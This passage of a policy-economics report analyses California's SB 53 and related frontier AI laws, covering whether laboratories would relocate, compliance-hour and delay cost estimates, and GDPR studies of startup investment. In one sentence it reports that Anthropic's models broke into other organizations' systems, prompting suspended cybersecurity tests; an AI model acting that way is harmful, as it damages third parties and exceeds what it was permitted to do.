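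The decision supports Wiener's view because it lets a state set conditions on what is sold there, even if sellers must change their practices in another state. But the pork law applied only to meat sold in California, whereas SB 53's duty to report on internal models applies even when there is no sale in California. California would have a weaker case for enforcing that duty against a laboratory in Texas than for requiring a public report on a model that Californians can buy. So r probably differs between duties, although the internal summaries take too little work to be worth moving to avoid.

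Companies can gain from threatening to leave even when they would lose by leaving, because lawmakers do not know A or M and fear guessing wrong. Technology companies told California politicians in 2025 that restrictive AI laws would drive them out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California backs down on AI laws* (2025). Activists said the tactic appeared to have worked. One of the bills, AB 1064, would have restricted minors' use of companion chatbots, which simulate friends or partners. A rule about who may use a product is close to the r = 0.95 case, so moving the head office would have saved an operator very little, and the threat should have carried little weight. Newsom vetoed the bill, but the reason he gave was a fear that it would unintentionally keep minors from using AI tools at all.

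### Rules about where the work happens

A rule that applies to companies because they do research in California gives them a much stronger reason to move. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature on budgets, reviewed a proposed ballot initiative of this kind in January 2026. The initiative covered companies that do substantial AI research and development in the state and exceed certain size and capability thresholds. A new commission could, in limited circumstances, delay increases in a model's capabilities, and could fine a company up to 20% of its California revenue. A company that moved its research out of the state would no longer be covered, so it would escape even the fines and fees based on its California sales. The office wrote that companies might change their research or investment decisions in response, which would affect tax revenue, but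 that "whether this would occur is uncertain".

The cap on automated AI research in the November 2026 recommendations could have the same effect. Automated research can run for months on models that nobody outside the company uses, so California would have no sale to regulate during that time. If lawmakers applied the cap only to research done in the state, r would be near zero.

C would also be much larger than for a reporting rule. For Anthropic, whose business strategy depends on recursive self-improvement, a cap that bound only Californian laboratories could cost more than any amount of paperwork. Wiblin explains that another part of the plan would require companies to prove that they follow the rules, and that a court could forbid any further model development without that proof.

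Lawmakers could raise r by forbidding the sale in California of any model whose developer had exceeded the cap anywhere in the world. The pork decision gives such a law some chance in court, but the law would burden interstate business far more than a rule about pig pens does. It also would not restrain a laboratory that kept its best models for itself.

The cap's wording would determine what a company had to move. Engineers in San Francisco already direct computing jobs in other states. If the cap covered only computers located in California, a laboratory could send its automated research to a data center elsewhere without moving any employees. If it covered any research that people in California direct, those people would have to move. There might not be many of them, because automation reduces the number of researchers needed for each experiment. A laboratory that succeeded at automation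 would have fewer people to relocate and less to gain from San Francisco's large pool of engineers, so A and M would both fall just as the cap began to matter.

### Is there time to move?

Wiblin believes that the companies could not leave quickly enough to escape. He argues that AI systems may be able to do essentially all the work of developing their successors as early as the summer of 2027, and that a laboratory cannot move all its researchers out of California in a matter of months. If his timing is right, the inequality supports his conclusion. A laboratory that expected the next six months to settle its position would have to recover the moving cost in that time. In the example above, M ÷ T would rise from $50 million to $1 billion a year, not counting the interruption to research.

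Wiblin's argument also depends on the law taking effect quickly. A law passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would take effect more than a year after the state published its recommendations, which is long enough for a company to lease offices in another state and move a research team. On his timeline, it would also come too late to cap the first round of self-improvement, so companies would have no urgent reason to leave. Only an urgency measure or a special session would put a cap in force before companies had time to prepare.

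The argument is also weaker if the technology develops more slowly. If recursive self-improvement is five years away, a laboratory can open a second research site and gradually move people there. Wiblin acknowledges this by limiting his claim to short timelines. He also talks about moving all the researchers, but a company might need to move only the few who run automated research.

Companies would probably sue before moving, because suing would be cheaper. Wiblin expects them to argue that the new laws violate free speech, reach beyond California's borders or, in the case of the shutdown power, deny them due process. A court order suspending the cap would remove the reason to leave, at least for a while. A company that lost would know better what the cap required and would have had time during the lawsuit to prepare a move.

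### How exempt startups could still pay

Startups below the thresholds have no heavy duties to escape, so the inequality has little bearing on them. Opponents argue that the costs will reach them through their suppliers and investors. Fortune (2024) quoted a letter in which Andreessen Horowitz predicted that SB 1047 would "stifle open-source AI development" and have a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small business. These predictions involve several mechanisms, some more plausible than others.

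A startup that builds on a large laboratory's model might have to pay more for it if regulation raises the laboratory's costs, depending on whether those costs grow with use. Writing a safety framework costs about the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. A rise in such a fixed cost gives a company no reason to change its price if it already charges the most profitable one. A cost that grows with use, such as reviewing suspicious requests or insuring against lawsuits, pushes prices up, especially if every competitor bears it too. SB 53 creates mostly fixed costs, so its effect on prices should be slight.

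Delayed access to new models is a more serious possibility. SB 53 requires no waiting period. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model, but no official has to approve the report, and the system card that laboratories commonly issue with a new model is enough if it contains the required information. Compulsory outside testing could cause real delay. Wiblin, who supports it, says there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth. With too few evaluators, laboratories would have to wait their turn. Startups would keep using the previous model in the meantime, and would miss the new model's improvements for the length of the delay. That loss might be small for a company selling a bookkeeping tool and large for one selling automated programming.

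Regulation might also discourage developers from releasing open-source AI, which depends on publishing a model's weights, its trained parameters. Startups like such models because they can adapt them freely without paying a laboratory for each use. A developer cannot take back published weights or control what others do with them, so it might stop publishing them if a rule held it responsible for later misuse. According to Transformer's *Wiener*, an account of a town hall in 2024, the senator dismissed claims that SB 1047 would hurt open-source developers and said it covered only the "absolute largest models". That does not fully answer the concern, because small companies could still lose access to large models made by others.

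SB 53 gives developers little reason to withhold weights, because it adds no liability and requires the same reports from open and closed developers. The shutdown duty recommended in November 2026 might give them more reason, because developers can't switch off copies on other people's computers. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by limiting the duty to copies the developer controls, as SB 1047 did.

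Lawmakers may also extend the duties to startups that modify other companies' models. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, explain why lawmakers might do so. A laboratory may train its model to refuse questions about acquiring chemical weapons, and a company that adapts the model may undo that training, deliberately or by accident. Exempting companies that adapt models would therefore leave a gap in the law. But these companies are numerous and varied, they may know too little about the original model to assess its dangers, and rules tend to burden small firms more. Regulating only the original developers can also hurt startups, since a laboratory that must prevent dangerous modifications may forbid useful ones too.

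Williams and colleagues, writing about the European Union and Britain, recommend voluntary guidance for everyone and some duties on the original developers. They would regulate companies that modify models only where those companies can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. California has so far been at least as cautious about regulating modifiers. SB 53 counts the computing used for later adjustments toward the threshold, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". On the natural reading, a startup that spends a modest amount adapting someone else's giant model is not a frontier developer. The new bills may not preserve this exclusion.

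### Thresholds and uncertainty

The computing threshold is fixed, while computing keeps getting cheaper. The law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that more models could cross the threshold over time, bringing more developers under the law. From January 2027, SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to advise the legislature each year on whether to change the definitions so that they keep applying to developers at the frontier and, for the heaviest duties, to well-resourced ones. This safeguard is limited because the department can only make recommendations, and neither the computing threshold nor the $500 million revenue threshold changes until the legislature acts.

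Even a startup that crossed the computing threshold would have light duties while its revenue stayed low. It would have to publish a transparency report, which the California Assembly's analysis of the bill describes as high-level, with no prescribed standards. The report must include basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, and a way to contact the company. The startup would also have to report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, but an employee who suffered retaliation could also sue a small one.

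The uncertainty argument is harder to dismiss. An investor who buys into a startup today cares about the rules that will apply when it is large, and SB 53 leaves those rules uncertain. In the law's findings, the Legislature promises to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it also says that their models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary. It is still unclear whether the proposals of November 2026 will cover startups. An investor could reasonably demand a lower price for a startup's shares because of this uncertainty.

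Abiri, a law professor, contends in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that clear rules reduce uncertainty, that unclear liability paralyzes companies, and that investment flows toward regulated markets. The point about liability is persuasive, because a company without a safety statute still faces lawsuits under general law and cannot be sure what a court will consider careful enough. The argument is less persuasive as a defense of California's rules in late 2026, when companies face laws that may soon change.

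Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns the environment. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. The comparison with AI is loose because pollution limits created demand for a different product, and Abiri credits them with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. A duty to publish safety plans creates demand mainly for auditors and safety tools, a much smaller market.

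California also offers startups a benefit in return, the public computing service CalCompute, but that part of SB 53 takes effect only when the legislature funds it. If lawmakers funded it through the proposed surcharge on audit fees and kept the exemption for small firms, large laboratories would subsidize their smaller competitors.

### Where the gains from AI arise

Supporters can also argue that most of the economic gains from AI come from using it, and that frontier rules barely affect use. Williams and colleagues provide some support, observing that the companies that build foundation models are unlikely to have the capacity or specialist knowledge to adapt them to every field, so other firms play a key part in delivering the benefits. A medical software company that uses its knowledge of hospitals to adapt a model it did not train has no obligations under SB 53.

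Britain did roughly the opposite. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes a strategy in which existing regulators governed AI where people used it, while the government avoided regulating the underlying technology. This spares the laboratories and puts the burden on companies that apply AI in finance, medicine or hiring, which are far more numerous than the laboratories and often smaller. Someone worried mainly about startups should therefore prefer California's frontier laws to rules on use, as long as those laws do not hold back the models that startups need.

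How much a delay would matter depends on the firm. A company whose product works well with last year's model can ignore a three-month wait for the next one. A company competing to offer the most capable coding assistant could lose its customers during that wait, but only if its rivals had access to the new model sooner. If the same rule delayed the model for everyone, the company's position against its American competitors would not change, and its users would bear most of the loss.

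## Estimates of what compliance costs

Whether a company has reason to move depends partly on C, its yearly compliance cost. Few people have estimated C for frontier AI rules, and those who have did so before any company had to comply. Most of them estimated staff hours, and some multiplied those hours by a wage.

### Hours for the RAISE Act

The most direct estimate comes from *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that tends to oppose heavy regulation. Rinehart gave several language models the text of the RAISE Act as it stood in June 2025 and asked how many hours a frontier company would need to comply. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. A full-time employee works roughly 2,000 hours a year, so even the highest first-year estimate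 is less than a year and a half of one person's work.

Converting compliance hours into dollars requires an hourly rate, and Rinehart's earlier article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), lists several. California's official assessment of its new privacy regulations used $100.61 an hour for a lawyer. Rinehart found market rates of $148 an hour for a cybersecurity consultant and $395 for a contract software engineer.

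| Hourly rate | Cost of 2,810 hours | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $2 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer, $100.61 | $283,000 | 0.06% | 14% |
| Security consultant, $148 | $416,000 | 0.08% | 21% |
| Contract engineer, $395 | $1.1 million | 0.22% | 55% |

Large law firms charge far more than this, but even at $1,000 an hour the bill would be $2.8 million, or 0.56% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the strictest requirements.

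Hardly any startup with $2 million in revenue would have to pay the high costs in the last column. New York's final act also leaves out companies that only build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary. A startup of that size could still be covered if it had trained its own giant model. But the bill that Rinehart priced applied only to models that cost at least $100 million to train, and $283,000 is less than 0.3% of that. Such a company pays for both its lawyers and its chips with investors' money.

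The top of Rinehart's range is probably too high. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, a task-by-task estimate generated by Anthropic's model Claude, is probably one of the answers he collected, because its totals almost exactly match the top of his range. It estimates 400 to 600 hours for writing safety protocols, 400 to 500 for legal work such as reviewing contracts, and 300 to 400 for dealing with auditors. But its tasks add up to less than its stated totals. The first-year tasks add up to 1,900 to 2,600 hours, compared with a stated 2,100 to 2,800, and the tasks for later years add up to 800 to 1,115 hours, compared with a stated 1,200 to 1,600.

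The bill also changed after Rinehart's exercise. Lawmakers dropped the annual audits and the act's own section on protecting employees, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Without those two items, Claude's list totals 1,400 to 1,950 hours in the first year and 540 to 755 in later years. The final law also added some work, including a transparency report for each new model.

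These figures also include work that a laboratory would do without a law. Assemblymember Bores wrote that the act "will not require many changes" from what most AI companies already do, which is the closest any sponsor has come to estimating the cost. If he is right, the act adds a fraction of the hours above, mostly for the legal checking that a binding duty requires.

### Official figures

In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers report large training runs every quarter, using the same threshold of 10^26 operations that California later adopted. The rule also covered owners of very large computing clusters and would have given companies 30 days to answer the department's follow-up questions. The department estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that the rule would take 5,000 hours a year in total. It counted between zero and 15 companies above the thresholds, all of them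 well-resourced, and expected no significant effect on small firms.

Dividing 5,000 hours by 15 companies gives the commonly cited figure of 333 hours each. At the lawyer's wage, that costs about $33,500 a year. But 15 was the department's upper limit. If only five companies had to report, the same total would come to 1,000 hours each.

Rinehart reports that three trade groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, called the 5,000-hour estimate far too low. The only dollar figure he found came from Peko Wan, who runs a company that lets shops accept cryptocurrency. She expected the rule to cost each company $570,000 to $815,500 a year, which at the lawyer's wage implies three or four people working full time on quarterly reports. Her own company would not have been subject to the rule. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule in January 2025, so the estimates were never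 tested.

Rinehart tested the official numbers by asking three language models to play a compliance officer. For the Commerce rule, the estimates were 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. He concluded that governments systematically underestimate compliance costs. The later-year estimates for California's privacy rules support him, because all three models' estimates were well above the official figures. The first-year estimates are less clear, since ChatGPT's were below the official numbers for the Commerce rule and one of the California rules. The result depends heavily on the model used. Rinehart also compared the estimates with other forecasts rather than with what companies actually spent, so the exercise can't show which forecast was right.

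His argument that official estimates are unreliable in general is stronger. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reviewed 200 estimates of paperwork time. It found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

California's lawmakers did not estimate what SB 53 would cost developers. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025), in *SB 53*, looked only at the cost to the state, using an earlier version of the bill that included audits. The Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterward on eight staff and some consultants. At about $250,000 a post, the 1.4 posts implied by Rinehart's highest figure would cost roughly $350,000, close to the estimates in the table. It is odd that the state wanted eight people to read documents that one or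 two people at each company could write, though part of the reason is that the state's staff would also investigate and sue.

The European Union has not estimated the cost of its safety duties for frontier models either. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the only mention of cost in the EU's code of practice is that managing the most serious risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". The article also cites Germany's Federal Statistical Office, which estimated in 2024 that one high-risk system would cost about $600,000 to bring into compliance and another $100,000 a year. In EU law, a high-risk system is one used for a sensitive purpose such as hiring or medical care, whatever the size of the model. The German figure is therefore little help in estimating OpenAI's costs. It is more relevant to a small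 European company with a recruitment tool. If that company had $2 million in revenue, its first-year cost could equal 30% of revenue.

Belfield (2024), a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a computing threshold would select companies that can afford to comply, since they can already pay for a frontier training run. He expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what development does, but he doesn't calculate the cost. The hours estimates support his expectation only for paperwork.

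### Why some totals run to billions

Estimates in the billions are for rules on privacy and automated decisions, which cover far more businesses than a frontier law would. California's privacy act applies to 52,326 businesses. Economists working for the state estimated that new rules under that act, on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions, would cost about $3.4 billion in the first year, or roughly $65,000 per business on average. If 15 companies each spent 2,810 hours complying with a frontier law, at the lawyer's wage, the total cost would be about $4.2 million.

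Some of the larger totals also appear to contain an arithmetic error. Rinehart uses the state's own numbers to put the ten-year cost of the rules on automated decisions at $18 billion to $28 billion. But the state's numbers are $835 million in the first year and at most $250 million in each later year, which add up to about $3.1 billion before discounting. Rinehart's upper figure is about nine times as large. He seems to have taken a sum that already covered ten years and multiplied it by about 9.2, the factor that converts one year's payment into the value of ten annual payments at his 2% discount rate. His more extreme total of $210 billion, which assumes that every business hires contractors at market rates, fits the same pattern.

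The problem probably recurs in Rinehart (2025), *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, on AB 1018, a bill about automated decisions in areas such as housing, jobs and credit. Most of his cost estimates are $2 million to $6 million per firm over a decade, and the highest is $8.3 million. Yet the highest first-year cost he reports is $132,000. Even at twice that amount every year, a company would spend $2.6 million in ten years.

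The cost of these broader rules is substantial even after correction. AB 1018 would cover so many ordinary business tools that California's water board feared its Excel workbooks might count. According to StateScoop, a state Senate committee estimated that public agencies alone could pay hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Rinehart acknowledges that his totals for the whole economy include more companies than the bill would regulate. Those totals are also for a much broader law than SB 53, so they don't show what SB 53 would cost.

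### Audits, security and delay

Estimates based on staff hours leave out most of the large costs. Claude's list includes time for choosing and briefing an auditor but not the auditor's fee. If five outside specialists spent three months examining a laboratory at $395 an hour, they would charge about $1 million. SB 53 does not impose this cost because a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 was deleted from the bill, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. Illinois will require such audits starting in 2028.

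Security could cost much more, and none of the estimates includes it. Belfield cites a scale of five security levels from the research organization RAND and reports that in 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, which should stop most criminal gangs. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own level, so it adds little to a company's security costs unless the company promises more security than it already has.

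Penalties affect how much care a company takes, but they aren't a cost of compliance, since a company that complies doesn't pay them. A single maximum penalty in California is about three and a half times the $283,000 estimate, so avoiding one would justify several more months of legal review.

Delay may be the largest cost these estimates omit, and laboratories have recently imposed delays on themselves. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026. Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to protect its technology from theft, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Anthropic also suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises after its models had broken into other organizations' systems. OpenAI's share filing is still confidential, so outsiders can't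 use its accounts to estimate what the August pause cost. Anthropic's filing allows a rough calculation for a comparable company.

Anthropic spent about $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use. That is about $230 million a week, so leaving all of those chips idle for two weeks would waste about $460 million, more than 1,600 times the $283,000 paperwork bill. A pause would save Anthropic little because it must pay for most of its capacity whether or not it uses it.

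That is close to a worst case, because a company that pauses one kind of training can use the chips for something else. Anthropic told investors that customers want more computing than it can supply, so it could sell them some of the idle capacity, although chips bought for training may suit that work less well.

The other part of the cost is delayed revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, or about 13% a month. If a one-month delay pushed all of that growth back by a month, Anthropic would lose about $2 billion in a quarter like the third. This too is an upper estimate, because sales of existing models would keep growing during the delay.

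Both figures apply only if a rule causes a delay, and SB 53 has no waiting period. They do show that a few days of compulsory waiting would cost a large laboratory more than all the paperwork in Rinehart's estimate. The voluntary delays suggest that laboratories sometimes find a pause of several weeks worthwhile. A compulsory pause would probably cost more than a voluntary one of the same length, because the company could not choose which training run to stop or when.

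### Shutdown orders and research caps

The paperwork estimates are almost no help in judging what the strongest proposals of November 2026 would cost. A company might need only a few hundred hours to write a shutdown plan, but an order to carry it out could stop the company's sales. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $183 million a day. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by usage, so most of its income would stop if its models were shut down.

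If a laboratory of Anthropic's size faced a 1% chance each year of an order that stopped all its models for a week, its expected loss would be about $13 million a year, or 45 times the paperwork bill. An order would more likely cover one model, and the loss would be smaller because customers could switch to another. Only losses from mistaken orders should count as a cost of the law, because a model dangerous enough to justify an order could cost its developer more if it kept running.

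A cap on automated research would take little staff time to obey but might still delay progress by months. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, offers a way to think about the size of the delay. It models a laboratory that divides its computing power among research on stronger models, safety research and customers. In the main scenario, progress rises with the square root of the computing power devoted to research, so halving that computing power slows research to about 71% of its former pace.

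His scenario begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the best human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The laboratory's research capacity doubles every 12 months as it adds chips, so its completed research after T months is proportional to 2^(T/12) − 1. At 18 months this equals 1.83. A laboratory working at 71% of full pace gets there when a full-speed laboratory would have reached 1.83 ÷ 0.71, or about 2.6, which takes 22 months. In this scenario, halving the share of computing used for research would delay the end point by about four months.

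The four-month figure follows from the scenario's assumptions and is not a forecast. California's proposed cap would limit only research done by AI systems, so a laboratory could shift some of the computing to research led by people. Gan's model is more useful for showing whom the delay affects. Customers wait longer for better models and, if the chips used for research could also serve them, for the computing power freed when the research ends.

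The hours estimates are relevant to one part of the research proposal, the quarterly reports on computing power, because these resemble the training reports in the Commerce Department's rule. A reasonable guess is that the quarterly reports would take a few hundred to a thousand hours a year.

Proposals to require approval before release are stricter than paperwork requirements but less strict than a cap. Belfield suggests that regulators could eventually refuse to authorize a model until its developer had run more tests or added safeguards. He argues that compliance would be a small fraction of development costs, but he does not account for the time a finished model would spend waiting for approval.

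### What a second state adds

A second state's law adds little to compliance costs if its rules match the first's. New York amended the RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's SB 53, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advises developers to start by checking whether they qualify as frontier developers under the New York law. A company that has already checked this for SB 53 can reuse most of the work.

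Claude's task list gives a rough idea of the remaining work. Establishing contact with a new regulator takes 50 to 60 hours, writing incident procedures 60 to 90, and consulting lawyers 100 to 120. If a second state required only these tasks, it would add 210 to 270 hours, or $21,000 to $27,000 at the lawyer's wage, about a tenth of the cost of complying with the first.

By the same reasoning, if a company needs F hours of work only once and s more hours for each state, complying in n states takes F + n × s hours. With the figures above, 50 states with matching rules would cost the company between $1.2 million and $1.6 million, at most 0.32% of $500 million in revenue. If every state made the company redo all the work, the total would be between $9.6 million and $13.1 million, or up to 2.6% of revenue. Supporters of a single federal law are right that differing state laws would cost more,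 but the paperwork would still be a small expense for companies of this size.

The two states' rules could still diverge. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that some provisions depart markedly from California's law and that New York's new office can write its own regulations. A shorter deadline is easy to handle, because a company that meets New York's for every incident also meets California's. Contradictory rules would be harder, for example if one state required a company to publish something that another treated as confidential. Both states allow for a federal standard on incident reporting. According to Cooley, a developer that chose to follow the federal standard in New York would only have to send the state copies of its federal reports.

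Unlike paperwork, delays required by different states can overlap. If three states each required 30 days of testing before a release and accepted the same tests, a company could satisfy all three in 30 days. If one state required 90 days, the company would have to delay the release everywhere for 90 days or release the model in the other states first.

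## Studies of startups under privacy and other regulation

Estimates of compliance hours are forecasts, but for older rules, economists can look at what startups and their investors did after the rules took effect. They have studied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, more closely than any other recent technology rule. A well-known study of French labor law is relevant to the revenue threshold in SB 53. Research on AI laws has barely begun.

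### Measuring a rule's effect

To estimate a law's effect on startups, economists compare changes among firms the law covers with changes among similar firms it doesn't cover, a method called difference-in-differences. They need the comparison because the number of startups would have changed even without the law. Suppose investors made 100 deals a month in Europe before a law and 104 after it, while American deals rose 20%, from 200 to 240. If European deals would also have risen 20% without the law, there would have been 120 a month, so the estimated effect of the law is a loss of 16 deals a month, or 13%.

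Nobody can observe what would have happened in Europe without the GDPR. Researchers can check that Europe and the United States followed similar trends before the law, but some other event may separate them afterward. Britain voted to leave the EU two months after the EU enacted the GDPR, and a large American corporate tax cut took effect five months before regulators could enforce the law. A triple-difference design helps by also comparing industries that the law affects heavily with industries that it barely affects. This removes the effect of any event that hit all European startups equally.

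A law can also affect the comparison group. If the law led investors in the example to move eight deals from Europe to America, America would have had only 232 deals without it, a rise of 16%. At the same growth rate, Europe would have had 116, so it would have lost 12 deals because of the law rather than the estimated 16.

Studies of American states are also difficult because states don't adopt laws at random. *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, from the UC Davis Graduate School of Management, reports preliminary results indicating that a state is more likely to pass AI legislation when its neighbors have done so. Texas, Maryland and Georgia passed the most AI laws over five years, 43 in total, and California was not among the top ten. A study that measured strictness by counting laws would therefore rank Texas above California.

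Funding totals are also a poor measure, since a few enormous deals can dominate them. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that computing infrastructure took 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but one pairing of investor and country accounted for most of that. The share falls to 28% when only the EU's 27 members are counted. Very large deals made up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide. A law's apparent effect on dollars invested could depend on whether one laboratory closed a funding round in March or May, so the number of deals is usually a safer measure.

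### Venture investment after the GDPR

The EU enacted the GDPR in April 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018. Companies need a legal ground, often the user's consent, to process personal data, and must let people see, correct and delete the data held about them. A company in Texas must also comply if it handles European customers' data. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger, so a startup with €2 million in annual revenue could in theory be fined ten times that amount.

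Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, compared technology deals in the EU, the United States and other countries from 2014 to 2019. European and American deals followed similar trends before 2016. After enforcement of the GDPR began, the monthly number of European deals fell 26.1% relative to American ones, with a similar result relative to other countries. First-round deals, which get a new company started, fell 17.8%.

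Younger companies lost more investment than older ones. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the journal publisher's summary of the article, reports a fall of 30.3% for companies up to three years old and about 31% for those that relied heavily on data. Companies selling to consumers lost more deals than those selling to businesses. The losses were largest in the first six months.

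Investors had two years' notice of the GDPR, but most of its effect came once regulators could enforce it. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* found considerably smaller effects between 2016 and 2018 than after enforcement began, although deals for consumer companies were already falling.

The size of the retreat also depended on how far away the investor was. Jia and colleagues measured these changes against American startups:

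| Investor's home | Fall in number of deals | Fall in amount per deal |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the EU | 22.2% | 41.9% |
| Another EU country | 15.8% | 35.8% |
| Same country as the startup | 12.1% | 28.1% |

The pattern suggests that uncertainty mattered as well as cost. A German startup's compliance costs are the same whether its investor lives in Berlin or Boston, but the Berlin investor has a better idea of how German officials will enforce the law. Local investors may also have had fewer good alternatives.

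Later work has narrowed the finding. The National Bureau of Economic Research digest *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarizes a newer study by the same three economists and Mario Leccese, which covers 97,717 deals. European deals led by American investors fell 21% relative to American deals, and the amount invested fell 13%. The researchers found no statistically significant decline among European investors, whereas the earlier paper had estimated that domestic deals fell 12.1%. The decline in American-led deals also eased over time, perhaps because investors adapted to the law.

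The estimated loss of American investment is about $1.6 billion a year. The digest puts European venture investment at 0.2% of GDP, or roughly $32 billion in an EU economy of about $16 trillion, so the loss is around 5% of the total. That is real damage, but much less than the 26% fall in deals suggests.

The current version, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), uses the triple-difference design. In the European industries most exposed to the law, financing rounds that included American investors but no European ones fell 19.2% in relative terms. That figure doesn't measure lost money. Some of the missing rounds probably went ahead with a European co-investor, since the digest of the previous version found American investors joining European partners more often. Two of the economists disclosed support from the Data Catalyst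 Institute, though their revisions have made the effect look narrower.

### Apps that left Google's store

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, reported far larger damage. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%.

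Their account of why this happened is simple. A developer launches an app if the revenue it expects, r, exceeds the development cost, C₀. The GDPR raises that cost to C₁ and cuts revenue by some amount Δ, because developers can no longer use personal data so freely to target advertisements. A new app is then worth launching only if

r − Δ > C₁

The owner of an existing app has already paid to develop it, so they withdraw it if its remaining revenue would not cover the cost of compliance.

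Developers cannot predict which apps will succeed, so a higher bar prevents some hits as well as apps that nobody would miss. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of launches. Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of their surplus, the value they get from apps beyond what they pay.

The study's serious weakness is that it had no untreated group for comparison, because the GDPR applies to any developer with European users and hardly any apps escaped it. Its main evidence was that the number of apps dropped when the law took effect. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was purging its store at the time. In December 2017 Google had announced that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, and it removed apps that their owners had not updated.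 Nearly 117,000 apps disappeared from the store in a single day about two months before the GDPR took effect. The number in Apple's store barely changed in the second quarter of 2018 and then fell from 2.03 million to 1.96 million, continuing a decline that had begun in 2016.

Google's purge of old apps is a good reason to distrust the claim that the GDPR removed a third of all apps. The comparison with Apple is less decisive than the Oxford researchers suggest. Apple charges developers $99 a year, while Google charges $25 once, so many of the neglected apps that a compliance cost would remove had already left Apple's store. The purge also doesn't directly explain why fewer new apps appeared, although the Oxford researchers point to stricter reviews and changes in how Google ranked apps.

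A survey of 650 German developers in the same paper avoids the problem because it covers what they had done themselves. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app that was already built. Among those who relied on advertising, 38% reported lower revenue. The survey left out developers who had already quit, so it may understate the harm. Its results still suggest an effect well short of a collapse, and they deserve more weight than the headline figures.

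### Concentration among web vendors

Websites rely on outside technology vendors to place advertisements, load content and measure visitors. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and the vendor market became 17% more concentrated.

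A large vendor can gain market share this way even while losing business. If a leading vendor has 40 of every 100 placements on websites, and websites drop 15 placements but only one of the leader's, it now has 39 out of 85, or 46%. In earlier slides, Johnson and colleagues suggested that privacy rules might favor large vendors because they have more resources for compliance, and because websites may prefer them anyway for their better products. The second reason would apply to any rule that makes customers use fewer suppliers, even one that costs every supplier the same.

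Janßen and colleagues describe the drop in vendor use as temporary. The study by Johnson and colleagues is still the most convincing of the GDPR studies for what it measures, because it compares the same websites immediately before and after enforcement. A one-week window leaves little time for other events to affect the results, but it is too short to show what happened to competition over several years.

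### French firms with 49 employees

French companies take on extra duties, including a works council and profit-sharing, when they reach 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studied how firms behave as they approach this threshold, measuring innovation by patents. The data covered more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank.

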